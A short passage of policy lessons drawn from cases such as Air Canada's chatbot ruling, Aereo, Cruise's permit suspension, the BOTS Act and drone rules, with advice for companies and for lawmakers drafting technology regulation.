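- Check what the agent tells customers, because the company will probably have to honour it, as Air Canada did.
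- Do not build the whole business on one favourable ruling. Aereo relied on the Cablevision decision and went bankrupt.
- After an accident, show officials all the evidence at once. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because officials said it had not done so.

The same cases offer lawmakers some advice on drafting:

- Define an offence by what someone does, not by the tool. Despite its name, the BOTS Act does this.
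- Give the duty to a company that can check the activity and loses money if it goes wrong. Stockbrokers fit that description better than Ticketmaster.
- Specify the test, as the 1852 steamboat act did and the 1838 act did not.
- Do not forbid future rules before the product is common. Congress made that mistake with hobby drones.
- Require prompt reports of incidents, including those abroad, so that no government has to wait months to learn of a breach, as Australia did.
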